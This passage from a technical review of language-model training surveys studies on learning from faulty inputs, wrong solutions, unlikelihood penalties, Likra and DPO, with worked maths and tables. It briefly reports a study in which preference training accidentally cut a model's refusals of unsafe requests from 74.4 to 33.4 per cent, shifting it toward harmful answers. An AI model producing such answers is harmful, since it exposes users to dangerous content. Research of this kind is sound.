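| Relations | 69.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 24.1 |
| "What" questions | 75.9 | 75.3 | 55.0 | 46.5 |

The model gained an average of 11.8 points on the kind of question it had practised and 1.9 points on the other kinds. Nine of the twelve scores on those other kinds rose and three fell, so the training does transfer, but weakly. Even this may overstate the transfer, because all four kinds of question come from similar captions and the same process, and there was no control model trained only on sound questions.

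Liu and colleagues' training helped much less when the fault was subtle. It raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy from 0.52 to 0.86 on questions where the absent object was chosen at random, but only from 0.60 to 0.65 when the object was one that often appears alongside those in the picture. A later model from the same project scored between 4.0 and 6.8 per cent on Xiao and colleagues' tests, barely above guessing, although its older base model may be partly responsible.

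The same is true of tools. The 7-billion-parameter xLAM declined 79.8 per cent of the obviously irrelevant tools on the Berkeley leaderboard but scored only 31.5 on When2Call. GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.6 on the first and 64.6 on the second, though Ross and colleagues had to score its When2Call answers by a different method. They also trained a model on requests randomly paired with unrelated tools. This improved its score on When2Call, the subtler test, so some of the training carried over, but the model again called tools too rarely.

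Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that reinforcement learning can cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80 per cent. Their most encouraging result is that making 10 per cent of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the refusal behaviour, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement extended to unfamiliar kinds of maths problem and even to factual questions. Supervised training on the same problems might not transfer as well, because reinforcement learning rewards responses the model produces itself.

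Alajrami and colleagues used the same six kinds of noise in training and in their main tests, and Lin and colleagues tested mainly for the fault they had trained on, so neither study settles whether a model can handle kinds of faults it wasn't trained on. To test this for business processes, a developer could train a model on cases with two steps swapped, like those of Pyrih and colleagues, and test it on cases with no review.

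## Training on wrong answers, or against them

In the faulty-input datasets, the target was always a good response. Models also produce many bad responses when they generate training data, and developers usually discard them. Developers can instead train a model to imitate these responses, correct them or avoid them.

### Imitating reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

The loss makes a target more likely whether or not it is true, so training on wrong answers can teach a model mistakes. It makes more sense when the target is a long solution whose steps are mostly sound. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve problems from a mathematics collection and from MMLU. They labelled a solution correct if its final answer matched the answer key and wrong otherwise. They then trained five models on only correct solutions, only wrong ones, or both. There were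 about 3,600 solutions of each kind for mathematics and 8,700 for MMLU.

After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B did equally well on maths tests with correct solutions (53.51) and wrong ones (53.48). On three tests of general reasoning, it averaged 51.44 with correct solutions and 66.19 with wrong ones. The other models showed a similar gap:

| Model | Maths, correct solutions | Maths, wrong solutions | General, before training | General, correct solutions | General, wrong solutions |
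|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

The advantage of training on wrong solutions was much smaller when the training data came from MMLU. On maths, now the unfamiliar subject, it averaged 2.0 points, and only three of the five models scored higher with wrong solutions. If we exclude one of the four maths tests, which has just 40 problems, all five models scored higher, by 0.6 to 4.9 points. On the general tests, which were closest to the training data, the Qwen models scored 2 to 5 points lower with wrong solutions.

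Tian and colleagues attribute the advantage to the variety of wrong solutions. They argue that correct solutions tend to follow similar templates while wrong ones fail in many different ways, so a model fits wrong solutions more slowly and is less likely to memorise shortcuts. They found that the loss fell more gradually on wrong solutions, and that models trained on them were less certain of the next token and wrote words like "wait" and "maybe" more often. Pyrih and colleagues make a similar claim about overfitting, but for undesired process behaviour rather than wrong solutions.

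If correct solutions caused overfitting, scores on unfamiliar tests should eventually fall with more training. Tian and colleagues made 20 passes through the data and published scores after every five. The 32B model trained on correct maths solutions improved on all three general tests at every checkpoint, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 46.8 to 54.3. The 7B model's scores mostly levelled off after ten passes. These models seem to have learned less from correct solutions that helped on other tasks, but there is little sign that further training on them did increasing harm.

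Some of the gap may also come from answer format. Before training, Llama scored 0.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would score about 10 per cent. It must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read, so these tests partly measure whether a model presents its answer properly.

### Wrong answers that may have been right

Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the wrong solutions by type of error, and they present the results as evidence of variety. But 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong maths solutions, or 71 per cent, fall into one category, "Evaluation System". Their prompt, printed in the appendix, lists only two errors in this category: "Incorrect Ground Truth", which means that the answer key is wrong, and "Correct Answer Parsing Error", which means that the grader misread a correct answer.

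If Gemini's labels are right, most of the "wrong" maths solutions may have been correct, and only 1,061 contained a real mistake. The true share is uncertain because Gemini may have mislabelled convincing but faulty solutions as errors in the answer key, and Tian and colleagues don't describe any check of its labels. In the MMLU data, Gemini attributed only 23 per cent of the "wrong" solutions to answer-key errors. The advantage was therefore largest in the maths data, where the smallest share of "wrong" solutions seems to have contained real mistakes.

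The wrong solutions probably also come from harder problems on average, because Qwen3-8B fails more often on those. Tian and colleagues removed solutions longer than 8,192 tokens, but they don't describe matching the problems by difficulty or topic. Solutions to harder problems would also be slower to fit and contain more hesitation, so the evidence for Tian and colleagues' explanation is equally consistent with a difference in difficulty.

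Results from their training method give some support to the idea that difficulty matters. The method gives more weight to examples whose loss is falling slowly, whether or not the answer is right. On the mixed maths data, it raised the 7B model's maths score from 52.7 to 55.2 and its general score from 65.6 to 67.3. A direct test of whether wrongness matters would compare a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, after removing any the grader had mismarked.

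Some of the solutions are wrong. In one, the model has to read a car's average speed from a graph. It misreads the scale, reads 160 miles as 320, and gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32. The rest of the reasoning is sound, so a model could still learn much from imitating it. But the solution also rechecks the misread distance several times and confirms it each time, so a model that imitates it is also trained to approve a mistake, which is bad for anomaly detection. A one-word target contains no sound steps to learn from, so if the target for "May approve come before review?" is wrongly "True", the model learns only the error.

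Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tried the same method on three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Average scores over seven tests fell in all three, by 0.3 to 1.8 points. On the two tests outside mathematics, the average rose in two models and fell in the third. The researchers didn't train these models on correct solutions for comparison, so the drop could come from the extra round of supervised training rather than from the wrong solutions.

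### Making the correction the target

It is safer to put a wrong solution in a masked prompt and train the model to correct it. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) collected wrong solutions from several models and had GPT-4 identify the wrong step in each, explain it, correct it and work out the final answer. Adding these corrections to the training data gave better results than training on worked solutions alone, across several models and reasoning tasks.

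For the clerk, the prompt would contain "register, approve, review", and the target would be an explanation that the review must come before the approval. This gives the model a reason, which a label such as "False" does not. As with faulty inputs, the data must also include correct solutions, with targets indicating that nothing is wrong. Otherwise, the model could learn to report an error in every solution.

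### The strength of a penalty

Penalising a wrong answer requires a different loss. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck and colleagues proposed one to stop models repeating themselves. For an unwanted token $c$ with probability $p_c$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}}=-\log(1-p_c)$$

This term is close to zero when the token is improbable and grows without limit as the token's probability approaches one. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes how Welleck and colleagues add it to the ordinary loss with an adjustable weight. The unwanted tokens are typically words that have already appeared in the text.

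To see how strongly the penalty acts, we need its effect on the model's scores. The model gives every token a score $z$, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities with $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Raising $z_c$ slightly changes $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, so the slope of the penalty is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}}}{\partial z_c}=\frac{1}{1-p_c}\cdot p_c(1-p_c)=p_c$$

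Training therefore pushes the wrong token's score down in proportion to the probability it already has. The push is 0.5 for an error with a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.001, so training against errors the model would rarely make teaches it very little.

The penalty also pushes up every other token $j$, by $p_c\,p_j/(1-p_c)$, so most of the push goes to whichever alternatives the model already prefers. Suppose the model has to name the step after "register", and the right answer is "review". The pushes on the scores are:

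| Next step | Probability | Training on "review" | Penalising "approve" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Archive | 0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Review | 0.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

Penalizing "approve" alone mainly promotes "archive", which is also wrong. Training on "review" already pushes "approve" down as hard as the penalty does. Using both doubles that push and leaves "archive" unchanged. A penalty therefore helps most when one particular mistake matters more than the others.

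If "True" and "False" are the only possible verdicts and their probabilities add up to one, penalising the wrong verdict is identical to ordinary training on the right one. When "True" is wrong, for example, the penalty $-\log(1-P(\text{True}))$ equals the ordinary loss $-\log P(\text{False})$. For a builder who already has correctly labelled anomalies, adding this penalty only increases the weight on those examples.

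With longer answers, the builder also has to know which tokens are wrong. In "register, approve, review", the first step is right, so penalizing the whole sequence would also discourage the model from starting with "register".

### Near misses

The formula suggests that plausible errors should teach more than absurd ones. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this with a different technique. They trained one copy of a model on questions with correct answers and another on questions with wrong answers, using the ordinary loss for both. To answer a multiple-choice question, they chose the option with the highest value of

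$$\log P_{\text{correct}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})-\log P_{\text{wrong}}(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})$$

Each copy learns by imitation, and the wrong answers count against an option only in the subtraction. Hamdan and Yuret call the combination Likra, for "likelihood ratio". They tested it on ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. Accuracy in per cent was:

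| Model | Test | Before training | Correct answers only | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Likra used twice as much data as training on correct answers alone, but the extra data doesn't explain the gain, because replacing the copy trained on correct answers with the original Mistral model gave similar results. Most of the improvement also came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more training updates and raised accuracy on ARC by nearly 15 points.

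Hamdan and Yuret reasonably conclude that a few wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have had the knowledge it needed for the test. Part of the gain could also come from the subtraction itself. A language model tends to give common phrases higher scores whatever the question, and subtracting one copy's score from the other's cancels much of this bias. That would explain why training the second copy on irrelevant answers to science questions, such as "is playing the piano", also helped. Likra still reached about 70 per cent on ARC with such answers.

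A text generator wrote the wrong endings in HellaSwag, so a model trained on them can learn to recognise machine-written text instead of endings that don't make sense.

Hamdan and Yuret provide better evidence for the value of near misses by comparing different kinds of wrong answers. They paired each ARC question with a wrong option from the same question, a wrong option from another ARC question, or text from an unrelated test. Likra did better when the wrong answers were more plausible. Wrong options from other ARC questions have much the same style as those from the same question, so style alone can't explain the difference.

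They also measured the probability each copy assigned to answers to test questions. Training on correct answers made those answers more likely but barely reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. Training on wrong answers made correct answers less likely, although the training data included none labelled as correct. This supports the worry that correct examples alone don't teach a model to reject plausible wrong answers, at least for questions like these.

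A developer could use the same method on the clerk's cases, training one copy of the model on valid cases and another on cases with a plausible fault. This would only help with judging cases, because Likra can't easily write text.

### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

To improve a model that writes its own answers, developers often use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains on a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$:

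$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{P(y^+\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(y^-\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns the difference between them into a number from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss falls when the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected answer's. Unlike the token-level penalty, DPO compares whole answers, so nobody has to mark where the rejected one goes wrong.

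Di and colleagues used DPO to test whether plausible errors make better rejected answers. They trained a separate model with a reversed reward, which favoured well-formatted and coherent solutions with a wrong final answer. These solutions served as the rejected answers, and correct solutions from the model being trained served as the preferred ones. They compared this with ordinary wrong answers, chosen only because the final result was wrong. All three models had already gone through reinforcement learning. The averages over seven tests were:

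| Rejected answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary wrong answers | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| Plausible wrong answers | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

(The averages that Di and colleagues print are lower, for example 39.43 and 39.89 in the first column, because they divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.)

Plausible errors worked better than ordinary ones in all three models, but scores were only 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than without DPO. In the larger Qwen model, the whole gain came from ARC, where accuracy rose from 85.7 to 90.4, while the average of the other six tests fell slightly. Di and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so gains this small may not be reliable.

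In their ablation, DPO lowered the larger Qwen model's maths average from 33.3 to 27.0 when rejected solutions weren't required to have a wrong answer, and raised it to 34.5 when they were. Data like that of Tian and colleagues would therefore be risky to use with DPO. Although imitating a correct solution that a grader has marked wrong is harmless, penalising it teaches the model to avoid good reasoning.

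### When the right answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities during training, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.5 and the wrong one with 0.2. If these drop to 0.25 and 0.01, the right answer's probability has halved, but the wrong one's has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value. With $\beta=1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.095. The total probability of all other answers has risen from 0.3 to 0.74, and the loss doesn't require any of those answers to be good.

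In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. They showed it by training models on a single prompt that asks for a one-word reply to a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest. This was mostly harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes". But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

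A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places words on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. A word's score is its position multiplied by the model's internal state, a single number. If "No" is the right answer and "Never" the wrong one, DPO changes the state in the direction of the right word's position minus the wrong word's, which is $-2-(-3)=+1$. Increasing the state by 1 changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both. Razin and colleagues derive the same effect for real models, which use vectors with thousands of dimensions instead of single numbers.

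In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the model's internal representations over the preferred and rejected answers. Their similarity score, CHES, is

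$$\text{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the two answers have similar representations, and the second subtracts the similarity of the preferred answer to itself. Pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. Removing these pairs preserved refusals more effectively than adding an ordinary loss on the preferred answer.

This finding can be compatible with the advice to use near misses, though the two seem to conflict, because a wrong solution can look convincing without having a high CHES score. Di and colleagues selected theirs for coherence and don't report CHES scores or the probability of the preferred answers. Razin and colleagues found that simpler measures, such as shared words, don't identify the harmful pairs. A builder can't tell from the text alone whether "register, review, approve" and "register, approve, review" make a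 harmful pair, and would have to compute the score for the model being trained.

Displacement isn't inevitable, since Xiao and colleagues used preference training on faulty questions about images and improved accuracy without harming general ability. Developers should still track the probability of the preferred answers during training, because the loss can fall without those answers becoming more likely.

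### The effect of penalties over time

Penalizing the wrong answers in the training data could make a model handle new prompts better, or merely stop it from repeating those answers. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the DPO update into a part that raises preferred answers and a part that lowers rejected ones. They collected the fully trained model's answers to prompts it hadn't trained on, then measured whether each part of the update made those answers more or less likely at each earlier stage of training.

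On prompts like those in the training data, the push towards preferred answers caused most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the penalty had no clear guiding effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the preferred answers at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the penalty pushed it away from them. Later in training, these effects reversed. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern in two models, with 1.7 and 2.8 billion parameters.

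In separate experiments, they also removed the penalty from early training and the preferred answers from late training. Both changes lowered the share of responses that a judge preferred, so each part helped even while it opposed the other. They interpret the early penalty as regularisation that keeps the model from committing too strongly to the preferred answers.

This is the best evidence here that penalties affect behaviour beyond the training prompts, but the test was fairly easy. Both datasets consist of requests for helpful replies, so the new prompts weren't unusual. The final answers are also only the model's outputs, which may be incorrect. Regularisation can also work without wrong answers. *Learning from the Undesirable* (Nam, Kim and Jeong, 2025) reduced overfitting using only ordinary training examples, by keeping a model's internal representations stable under a simulated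 harmful update.

Reinforcement learning also uses penalties, but it applies them to wrong answers the model has just produced, which are errors it is prone to make. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on maths problems, using only correct answers, only wrong answers, or both. On four tests outside the training domain, the smaller model averaged 44.1 with correct answers only, 46.1 with wrong answers only and 44.9 with both. They also added distracting text to maths prompts. This lowered the smaller model's score by 7.3 points before training, 12.1 after training on correct answers only, 11.4 after training on both and 6.5 after training on wrong answers only. Learning only from correct answers therefore made the smaller model more fragile, and penalising errors as well hardly helped. Only training on wrong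 answers alone avoided the problem. The larger model didn't show this pattern. It lost more than 20 points to the distracting text in every version, and the version trained only on correct answers lost the least.
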